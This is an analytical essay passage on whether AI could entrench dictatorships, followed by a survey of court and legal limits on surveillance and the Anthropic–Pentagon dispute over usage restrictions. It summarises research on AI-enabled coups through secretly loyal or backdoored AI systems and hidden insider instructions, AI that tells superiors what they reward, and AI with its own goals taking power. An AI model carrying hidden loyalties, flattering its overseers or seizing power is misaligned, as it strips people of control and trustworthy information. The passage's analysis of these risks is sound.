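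Caplan thinks surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because after Stalin's death the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, and the people who ended the system were secret sceptics inside the party. He therefore worries more about brain scans that could expose those sceptics, drugs or genetic selection that could make people docile, and medical advances that could keep a dictator alive.

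Caplan was writing before large language models existed, and they might do some of what he expected from brain scans. A model that read everything an official had written for twenty years might notice doubts that colleagues had missed. Plotters are hard to find in a whole population because they are rare, but sceptics could be more common among senior officials, which would make a ruler's search easier. Suppose 500 of 5,000 senior officials are secret sceptics, and a model flags 80% of the sceptics and 10% of the loyal officials. It would flag 400 sceptics and 450 loyal officials, so nearly half of its flags would be right. A ruler who dismissed all 850 would cut the share of sceptics from 10% to about 2.4%. A purge that large might also frighten loyal officials into plotting.

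### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a feared dictator depends on thousands of people to arrest opponents, collect taxes and guard prisons. Those people could refuse an order, carry it out badly or warn the victims. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup failed within three days.

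An illegal order is less likely to succeed if it needs many people to obey it. If it needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If copies of one AI system replace the commanders, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so a ruler who has made sure that one copy is obedient has little to fear from the others.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helped build AI systems could give them a loyalty that later users would not detect. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons. All three could happen in a democracy, so AI might create new dictatorships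 as well as prolong old ones.

Workers also have power over a ruler who needs their labour and taxes, because they can strike. A government that got most of its income from automated companies could ignore a strike. Some oil-rich governments already depend little on taxing their people.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered how long such a government could last in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They use "lock-in" to mean that some feature of the world becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Human institutions drift because new people interpret the founders' wishes differently, but software can be copied exactly, and error-correcting codes can repair damaged copies. The founders could therefore store a detailed record of their goals, perhaps as an AI system that answers questions about what they would have wanted. Other AI systems would govern,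 fight and police according to that record, and could replace any copy whose behaviour had drifted. The paper argues that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if no rival were strong enough to overthrow it.

They claim only that this would become technically feasible. They also assume that developers can make highly capable AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal, which nobody has yet shown how to do.

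### How AI might protect a regime from its usual ends

Regimes have fallen because of popular revolts, elite defections, failed successions, bad information and foreign rivals. AI could reduce each of these dangers, though sometimes it would create another.

A government can use AI to find the organisers of a revolt before a crowd gathers, and evidence from Chinese prefectures suggests that face recognition already reduces unrest somewhat. Once millions of people are on the streets, identifying them matters less than being willing to shoot them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who defied the headscarf law, yet there were still protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It still needed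 people who were willing to shoot, but autonomous weapons could remove that need.

Members of the elite who want to remove a leader have to talk to one another, and an agency can monitor a few thousand officials far more closely than a whole population. But an automated army would give conspirators a new target. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, backdoors, instructions hidden by insiders and cyberattacks as ways to take over the AI systems that control a military. An attacker who hacked a robot army might gain control of it instead of just destroying equipment. The ruler would no longer have to worry about hundreds of unreliable commanders, but he could lose power through a single security flaw.

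The death of a leader would matter less if AI officials kept following the founder's instructions. A reforming heir could then order the release of prisoners and find that the system would not obey. The founder would still have to decide who may change the instructions. If nobody can, the regime cannot correct a mistake that its founder did not foresee, but rival heirs will fight over any power to change them.

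Rulers also receive bad information because their subordinates are afraid to report failure. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the underlying problem the "dictator's dilemma", in which repression hides discontent and so leaves the ruler less secure. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) describes the dilemma as common to very different dictatorships. AI might help by reading records directly instead of summaries passed up through several layers of officials. A speaker in Truex's *Will AI create permanent dictatorships?* suggests that machines could also ease the principal-agent problem, in which the people doing the surveillance have different aims from the ruler who employs them.

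Foreign rivals might be the hardest danger for a dictatorship to remove. Caplan's closed countries fall behind because they cannot borrow ideas, but if AI could do most scientific research, a closed country might keep up on its own. But free countries would have the same technology and would still make it look bad by comparison. The danger would disappear only if one power came to dominate the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. Bostrom had already suggested to Caplan that a breakthrough in AI might allow this. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Whether a lead could become permanent depends mainly on how quickly the leader would pull ahead and how quickly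 others could copy or steal the technology.

### What a lower yearly risk of collapse would do

Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of collapse have large effects over a century. If that risk is h and stays constant, the chance that the regime is still standing after t years is

S = (1 − h)ᵗ

With a 2% yearly risk of falling, about 13% of regimes would survive for a century and practically none for a thousand years. With a 0.2% risk, 82% would survive for a century and about 13.5% for a thousand years. The average life of a regime is one year divided by the yearly risk, so it would rise from 50 years to 500. These rates are only illustrative, and real risks vary over time. For example, they jump when a leader dies.

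Removing most of the dangers wouldn't be enough to make a regime permanent. Suppose each of the five dangers contributes 0.4 percentage points to the 2% yearly risk. If AI eliminated four of them, the remaining risk would be 0.4% a year, and only 67% of regimes would last a century and fewer than 2% a thousand years. The total risk would have to fall to about 0.07% a year for a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, and below one in a million a year for an even chance of lasting a million years, which Finnveden and his colleagues think possible.

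Uncertainty about h, the yearly risk that the regime falls, matters more than the average value of h. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI leaves this risk at 2% and a 10% chance that AI cuts it to 0.01%. The regime then has about a 9% chance of lasting a thousand years, nearly all of which comes from the case where AI cuts the risk. Using the average risk of about 1.8% would make a thousand-year regime seem almost impossible. Someone who thinks AI will probably fail to protect dictators can therefore still reasonably worry about a permanent dictatorship.

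Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most about a one-in-five chance, because a higher chance would push the total above 5%. He called the estimates guesswork, but they show that he was far more worried about world government than about any particular technology.

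### Why AI may not cure autocracy

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI presents rulers with a "calibration dilemma". If the threshold for flagging people is low, grievances grow, the police are overwhelmed and citizens learn that obedience will not keep them safe, but a high threshold gives the ruler a false sense of security. Human review would catch some errors, but it would also slow the system down and require staff again.

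The data are also unreliable because people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. They use coded language or leave their phones at home. They also pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Officials distort the data too. A local official may leave incidents out of his reports if the leadership wants stability, or exaggerate threats to look hard-working if it wants vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate the systems' accuracy. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that the resulting figures can look authoritative, so a leader may trust them more than an official's report.

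Eddie Yang's paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023) applies the same idea to training data. People who fear punishment reveal less, so the AI has less to learn from. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that the AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, and that data from freer countries improved its performance. Caplan's world state would have no freer countries to take data from. The absence of other countries would protect it from comparison, but could also make its AI worse.

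Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between thresholds, tightening control at sensitive moments and abruptly loosening it after a backlash. Their main example of this "threshold whiplash" is China's zero-Covid policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. Protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation since the pandemic began. At the same time, it detained or pressured some protesters.

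The example supports their argument only partly. Most protesters were angry about lockdowns, which a government can impose without AI. The red codes that Zhengzhou's officials gave to bank depositors were deliberate misuse, not a prediction error. The Communist Party also stayed in power. The episode shows that a government with extensive surveillance can misjudge the public and have to retreat, but not that surveillance cannot keep it in power.

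Hidden opinions can also help the ruler. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models a regime so repressive that neither the dictator nor the opposition knows how popular it is. Someone who hates the government but thinks everyone else supports it is unlikely to protest. The danger for the ruler is that hidden opinions may come out all at once, as they did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

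Anastasopoulos and Lian think much of AI's power comes from people's belief that it sees everything, and that this "panopticon bluff" can collapse once people see the system fail. That seems plausible for the cameras that women in Tehran openly defy. It is less convincing where the police punish people whether or not the system was right, because people who know the system makes mistakes can still be punished for one.

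### Which limits would survive better AI

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can shift the trade-off between false positives and missed threats but never remove it, and that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of searching a large population for a few threats. But better software can lower the false-positive rate. At an error rate of one in 100,000, a search of a million people that included ten real threats would flag only about ten innocent people, along with nearly all the real threats.

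No software can detect an intention that has left no trace, so some errors would remain. Better AI could still make them less harmful to the ruler by following up every alert without waiting for human reviewers. But a dictator may not need better AI. The features that Sania and colleagues found to enable authoritarian practices include pooled government records, gaps in regulation, users who ignore the safeguards, and data that single out vulnerable groups. None of these requires accurate AI, and Xinjiang's police used simple rules to detain people on a mass scale.

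Fewer reports would be falsified as AI replaced officials, provided the AI did not learn to give its superiors the answers they rewarded. People would still hide their opinions, but if cameras and microphones covered their homes as well as the streets, they would have fewer places to share them and would find it much harder to organise. Objections based on poor data are therefore good reasons to doubt today's systems but weaker reasons to doubt much more capable ones. Even if these objections were all correct, they would mainly show that AI leaves rulers badly informed, and Caplan's history suggests that badly informed rulers can be very secure.

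Trusting the AI becomes harder as it improves. A ruler can threaten a disobedient general's family, but he can't threaten a program in the same way. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states will find AI systems developing in ways they can neither predict nor punish, and that this will make those states less secure in the long run. It adds that automation will leave them with more unneeded and disaffected citizens. The second claim is weaker, because people without jobs may have stronger grievances but can no longer threaten to stop work.

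According to a comment posted under *AI-enabled coups*, a person who uses AI to seize power has to rely on it heavily, because most people oppose the plan and he cannot easily use them to check what the AI is doing. If the AI has goals of its own, he will have made it much easier for the AI to take power for itself. That would end his rule without restoring anyone else's freedom.

Even with better AI, a dictatorship would also still face foreign competition, as long as several countries had the technology. A dictator whose neighbours are free and equally advanced still has to worry about what his officials see abroad and whether his army could win a war. Whether a dictatorship lasts would therefore depend at least as much on the number of independent powers as on the quality of its surveillance.

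### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Caplan's argument conflicts with the case for worldwide monitoring. He warns that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever large movements believe that only great sacrifices can prevent a grave danger, and that people could use exaggerated fears of doomsday to justify a world government. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, but he thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction.

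The choice can be written as a comparison. A surveillance system is worth building if

ΔC × L_C > ΔT × L_T

where ΔC is how much the system reduces the chance of catastrophe, L_C is the loss a catastrophe would cause, ΔT is how much the system increases the chance of lasting tyranny, and L_T is the loss that tyranny would cause. Even a system on standby adds something to ΔT, because a later government could switch it on, the danger that Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

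The table uses invented figures to show how sensitive the answer is. It measures both sides in years of worldwide tyranny and assumes that a catastrophe would be as bad as 100 such years. The tyranny lasts 50 or 500 years on average, which corresponds to a yearly collapse risk of 2% or 0.2%.

| Cut in catastrophe risk | Added risk of tyranny | Average length of tyranny | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Worth building? |
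|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | 50 years | 2 years | 0.5 years | Yes |
| 2 points | 1 point | 500 years | 2 years | 5 years | No |
| 0.2 points | 1 point | 50 years | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | No |
| 2 points | 0.1 points | 500 years | 2 years | 0.5 years | Yes |

A tenfold change in any one input can reverse the answer, and nobody knows any of the inputs to within a factor of ten. No one has tested whether mass surveillance can catch someone planning to kill millions, so ΔC could be close to zero. ΔT depends on the country's courts, army and politics, and L_T depends on how many of the events that usually end a dictatorship would be prevented by AI.

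The losses are also hard to compare. If catastrophe means human extinction, L_C includes every future generation, and even a tiny ΔC might seem to justify the system, but a permanent tyranny would affect all those generations too. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, while others would think any life with some hope of change is better than none. Multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses does not settle that disagreement.

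Caplan's estimate of the chance of lasting totalitarianism is about 25 percentage points higher with a single world government than with today's number of countries. If unification itself caused the whole difference, and if lasting totalitarianism and the catastrophe were equally bad, a surveillance system that required a world government would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 25 points to be worth building. That is possible only if the chance is already above 25%. A purely national system would avoid most of this added risk but would offer little protection against a pathogen released in another country.

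The two sides of the formula also affect each other. A totalitarian government could cause a catastrophe itself, by starting a war or by ignoring a danger that nobody dared to report, and this would reduce ΔC. Other precautions would reduce it too. If governments already screened DNA orders and vetted laboratories, there would be fewer attacks left for mass surveillance to stop, but it would increase the risk of tyranny just as much.

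## Laws, courts and oversight bodies as judges of legitimate use

How much a surveillance system increases the risk of tyranny depends partly on whether anyone outside the agency running it can refuse permission to use it. In democracies, courts, legislatures and specialised watchdogs have this job. They usually deal with requests about a known suspect or complaints about something the agency has already done.

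A warning that identifies no suspect is harder to judge. Suppose a friendly intelligence service reports that a small group plans to release a pathogen in a large city within two weeks. Its source has been right before but doesn't know who the plotters are, which city they will attack or which pathogen they will use. Officials would have good reason to search but no suspect, so they would have to start with people who are almost all innocent.

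### The tests that European judges apply

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence in 46 countries, and the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a government has broken it. The court requires surveillance to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Surveillance is lawful if a published law allows it and is clear enough for people to foresee when the authorities might use it. It is necessary if it serves a legitimate aim, such as national security, and meets a pressing need. It is proportionate if its benefit justifies the intrusion, which is unlikely if a milder measure would work. For secret surveillance, the court also looks for prior independent approval, because people who do not know they are being watched cannot complain.

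In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), campaigners and journalists challenged the bulk interception that Snowden had revealed. The British agency GCHQ copied traffic from internet cables and searched it with "selectors", such as email addresses. The European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages: intercepting messages, applying selectors, having analysts read the results, and storing or sharing them. It held that the intrusion grows with each stage, so a state needs safeguards at every stage.

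The judges accepted that a state may intercept messages in bulk to find threats it does not yet know about. But they found three faults in the British system. A minister approved the warrants instead of someone independent of the government, the applications did not describe the kinds of selectors to be used, and analysts could use selectors linked to a particular person without prior approval inside the agency. By then, Parliament had passed a law requiring a judicial commissioner to approve such warrants as well.

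One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, objected that the ruling opened the way to mass surveillance in Europe. The court relied largely on official reviews to judge the value of bulk interception, and concentrated on procedure. A government with careful procedures could therefore pass these tests even if its programme catches very few plotters.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court was stricter about a use that served no pressing need. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of his demonstration. Russia never confirmed that it had used face recognition, but the Strasbourg judges inferred that it had. They strongly doubted that Russian law set adequate limits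 on the technology, and in any case found its use unnecessary because Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody.

Glukhin won little except compensation that Russia was unlikely to pay. The Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia in 2022, and Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's later judgments. The court is also slow, and its final ruling on the British complaints came almost eight years after the first was filed in 2013.

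After the pathogen warning, the rules of the European Court of Human Rights would probably let a government search intercepted messages in bulk, because bulk interception does not require a named suspect. An independent official would still have to approve the purpose of the search and the kinds of selectors, such as the names of pathogens and laboratory supplies. The court would not review the request beforehand, so the protection would depend on this national official, who would have perhaps a few hours to decide and only the intelligence service's account of the danger.

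### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some uses of AI. The ban on social scoring covers public bodies and private firms that use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. A score breaks the rule if it leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to what the person did, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

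The Act also bans AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A developer might add a few past arrests to a personality profile and claim that the ban no longer applies because the prediction is not based "solely" on profiling or personality traits.

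Both bans cover only AI systems, and the Act's preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. The simple if-then rules used to send people to camps in Xinjiang might therefore fall outside the Act, although they would violate many other European laws.

Police may use live face recognition in public places only if a national law allows it and only for three purposes:

- to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
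- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it. A court or an independent authority must approve each use after checking that it is necessary and proportionate, including in its duration and in the area and people it covers. In an urgent case, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match.

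Looser rules apply to searches of recorded pictures, although these can identify the same person. In general, police searching recorded pictures for a particular suspect must request approval within 48 hours. The search that identified Glukhin from Telegram pictures would probably have counted as this kind of search.

The Act's largest gap is national security. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private contractor. If an intelligence agency shares a system with the police for ordinary law enforcement, that system does come under the Act.

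The pathogen warning might count as a "genuine and foreseeable" terrorist threat, which would give the police a permitted purpose. But they may use live face recognition only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, and the warning includes no names. If they obtained a photograph of a plotter at midnight, they could turn on the cameras at once and ask for approval the next day.

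A government could preserve evidence before investigators have a suspect's name. In a 2020 case brought by the group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state facing a serious, genuine and foreseeable threat to national security may order phone companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited period. A court or independent body must be able to review the order. Once investigators had a name, they could look back through the records.

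### Warrants and phone locations in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if they show probable cause and describe what they want to search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment did not protect cheques a customer had given a bank or phone numbers he had dialled. Under this rule, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, the customer had accepted the risk that the company would pass the information on.

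*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a series of shop robberies had obtained a suspect's phone-location records without a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search, because people carry their phones almost everywhere and cannot easily live without them. It did not decide whether police could get records for a shorter period without Fourth Amendment scrutiny.

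The Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police used a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to disclose whose phones were near a particular place. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. Police then obtained two hours of location data on nine of them, including movements outside that radius, and finally the names of three. Prosecutors charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie.

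The Court held, by six votes to three, that getting even two hours of this location data is a search. Justice Elena Kagan described the government's access to such a database as a "virtual panopticon" and wrote that data from a short period can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She also rejected the government's argument that users had chosen to share their location. Google had repeatedly urged them to turn the service on without telling them how often it would record them or that the government might get the data.

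In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito called the ruling an "irresponsible escapade" (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). He objected in part that it might not help Chatrie, since police did have a warrant. The majority left a lower court to decide whether that warrant was valid. Chatrie argues that because Google had to search its whole database to find the phones near the bank, it was a "general warrant", the kind of unlimited permission the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that accepting this argument could also end searches for everyone who had looked up a particular poison. Such a search might be one of the few useful steps after a vague warning.

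The ruling could eventually extend to other kinds of surveillance. Law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, quoted in Jacobs's *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, thinks it "plants the seeds" for requiring warrants to use networks of street cameras. But a change in technology has already made part of the ruling outdated. In July 2025 Google moved location records from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer police requests for them.

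The Supreme Court noted in Chatrie's case that police may still search location data without a warrant in an emergency if the need is compelling enough. But they normally still need probable cause. The pathogen warning gave no city, date or suspect, so police would not know where to draw the geofence.

### A secret court and an expired law

Foreign intelligence surveillance follows different rules. The Chief Justice chooses the eleven federal judges who sit on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government, though it can appoint an outside lawyer to argue another view. It approves individual targets for ordinary wiretaps inside the United States.

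Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the court instead approved a whole programme once a year. Agencies then chose foreigners abroad as targets and made American companies hand over the targets' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search for the American by name without a warrant.

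Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that existing orders stay in force until they run out. The FISA court had approved the programme in March, so it can run until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, intelligence director Jay Clayton told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he still wanted a quick renewal because companies might refuse to comply.

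The House had voted in April to extend the law to 2029 with more reviews and criminal penalties for misuse, but the Senate voted 52–47 against considering the bill. In early December 2026, Congress was still deciding whether to put a renewal in the annual defence bill. More than two dozen groups opposed including it there, in a letter reported by Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They wanted a proper debate on requiring the FBI to get a warrant before searching for information about Americans.

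The government argues that the programme works. Officials say more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing it would endanger American forces. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) summarises a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the watchdog that had earlier found little value in the bulk phone records. The staff learned of several threats to people and infrastructure that searches for information about Americans had helped to stop, and reported that the FBI followed the latest search rules 98.5% of the time.

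The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025, an increase that the intelligence director's office described as slight. If 98.5% of the 2025 searches followed the rules, about 111 did not.

Even these figures may be too low. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes an unpublished ruling in which the secret court criticised agencies for using filters to pick out particular Americans' messages without recording this as a search. The Justice Department now counts such filtering as a search, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, but nobody can add unrecorded searches to the old totals. In November the privacy group EPIC sued for the release of a Section 702 ruling that was 72 days overdue (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy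 group EPIC sues*).

Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that it would also make mistakes easier to find. In *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, the anonymous newsletter Locke Step compares the FBI's searches with its wiretap applications against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. An inspector general could find 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications because agents had made sworn statements to a court, whereas a database search leaves only a log entry. The government replies that it has already collected the messages lawfully, and that agents often need to search before they have enough evidence for a warrant.

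This disagreement would matter less than it seems in the first hours after the pathogen warning. An analyst could search the foreign messages for a pathogen's name without searching for any particular American, so a warrant rule limited to Americans would not stop him. The disagreement would matter once the search produced an American's name but too little evidence for probable cause. Past reform bills have included emergency exceptions. The warrant requirement that reformers want would not protect foreigners at any stage.

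### A watchdog that the president can dismiss

The secret court depends on the agencies to tell it what they have done, so someone else needs to check. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files, but it only reviews and advises. It could not approve or stop a search for the pathogen group, and would probably examine the search months later.

In January 2025 President Trump fired the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without the three members it needs for a quorum. Its staff could still write the 2026 report on Section 702, but they do not have the authority of a board with members from both parties. James (2026) says in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that Trump gave no cause for firing the two members who are now suing.

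The two privacy board members' case has become harder to win. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended protections against dismissal at independent agencies (Bureaucracy Times, *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off*, 2026). The members' lawyer told an appeals court in November that the privacy board is different because Congress deliberately moved it out of the president's office (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). If they lose, a president could fire the board's members whenever they prepared an unwelcome report.

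### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

An agency that cannot get a warrant for location data may be able to buy similar data from a broker. The government argues that *Carpenter* applies only when it forces a company to hand over records, not when it buys them. *Maryland v. Macon* (1985) gives this argument some support. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not searched the shop, because the seller had offered them to any customer.

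Officials also argue that banning the government from buying data would do little for privacy. In April 2024 the Biden White House opposed such a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, partly because foreign adversaries and private companies could still obtain the same information. Buying data also gives investigators leads when they have too little evidence for a warrant, as they would after the pathogen warning.

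Critics say this last advantage is the problem. In Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight compares buying data to a police officer paying a landlord to let him into a tenant's flat. The comparison is imperfect, because a landlord has no right to sell access to the flat, whereas an app's terms often permit the company to sell data. But Kagan's doubts about whether Google's users really chose to share their location apply at least as well to people who tap "accept" on a weather app.

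The argument about foreign buyers is also weaker than it looks. Congress could restrict sales to all buyers, and in 2024 it barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to a few rival states, including China and Russia. A domestic agency also has powers over Americans that an advertiser lacks, such as the power to arrest them. The fear that the military might misuse such data has a precedent. According to Just Security, the US Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans during the Vietnam War while monitoring civil rights and anti-war groups.

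Under current law, the government has the stronger case that it may buy personal data. *Chatrie* did not address purchases. The House passed a bill against them in 2024, but the Senate never took it up, and similar bills are still pending. A 2024 policy requires intelligence agencies to protect "sensitive" purchased data, but it lets each agency decide what is sensitive and does not list location data as an example. During a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon gave an assurance that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but it does not count its data purchases as mass surveillance, so the assurance does not cover them.

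Voters can limit some data collection themselves. In November 2026 several American cities voted to remove Flock's number-plate cameras or require public approval for new ones, according to Mother Jones. Such votes do not affect data collected from phones.

In the pathogen case, an agency that already had a contract with a broker could search phone locations within minutes. It might look for phones that had been in both a laboratory and a hardware shop selling sprayers, and most of the owners would be innocent scientists and gardeners. No judge would have to decide whether the list justified visiting their homes, or order the agency to delete it afterwards.

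### China, where the same party watches and judges

China has privacy laws, and people can sometimes enforce them against companies. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the face data of a visitor who objected to its new entry system. China's 2021 data protection law also applies to government bodies. But the Communist Party controls both the police and the courts, and coordinates them through its political and legal commissions. In 2017 the country's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

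A Chinese judge therefore cannot safely tell the party that its surveillance is disproportionate. Even in the scandal over Zhengzhou's red health codes, a party disciplinary body rather than a court dealt with the officials responsible.

This arrangement would allow the fastest response to the pathogen warning, because the party could order phone companies, police and hospitals to search for the plotters without asking anyone's permission. But the party could also suppress the warning. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues in a private chat about patients with a disease that resembled SARS. Police summoned him four days later and made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. His warning concerned a natural outbreak, but an official who notices early signs of an attack would have the same reason to fear reporting them.

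### How often the alarm would ring

Emergency powers do less harm if emergencies are rare, and unspecific warnings may not be. Suppose each credible warning justified d days of monitoring the whole population, and n warnings arrived in a year at random times. The share of the year under monitoring would be about

1 − e^(−nd/365)

If each warning led to two weeks of monitoring, one warning a year would mean monitoring about 4% of the time. Ten would mean about 32%, or nearly four months, and 50 about 85%. A judge who approved every reasonable request might therefore approve almost permanent surveillance.

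Judges could require stronger evidence, but they would then refuse some requests about real plots. They could also approve narrower searches first, such as checking recent DNA orders and pathogen inventories, and allow wider ones only if these produced a lead. Every approval could expire after a few days unless investigators found something new. Agencies would object, sometimes correctly, that attackers might strike before new evidence appeared.

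## AI companies and their models as judges of legitimate use

A US government agency can buy location data and search it without a judge's permission, but it may need an AI company's permission to use the company's model for the search. The few private firms that own the most capable language models set conditions on how customers may use them and train them to refuse certain requests. In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic went to court after the company refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

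### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its ordinary one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, attacks on computer networks and some kinds of intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the defence department asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it had to rely on the contract. The department did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year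 agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

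Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

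At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Congress had created the designation to stop adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract.

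### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for the department's classified networks within hours of the ban. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful uses but names the surveillance laws that the department must follow. After public criticism, OpenAI said in early March that the two sides would add a clause prohibiting the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

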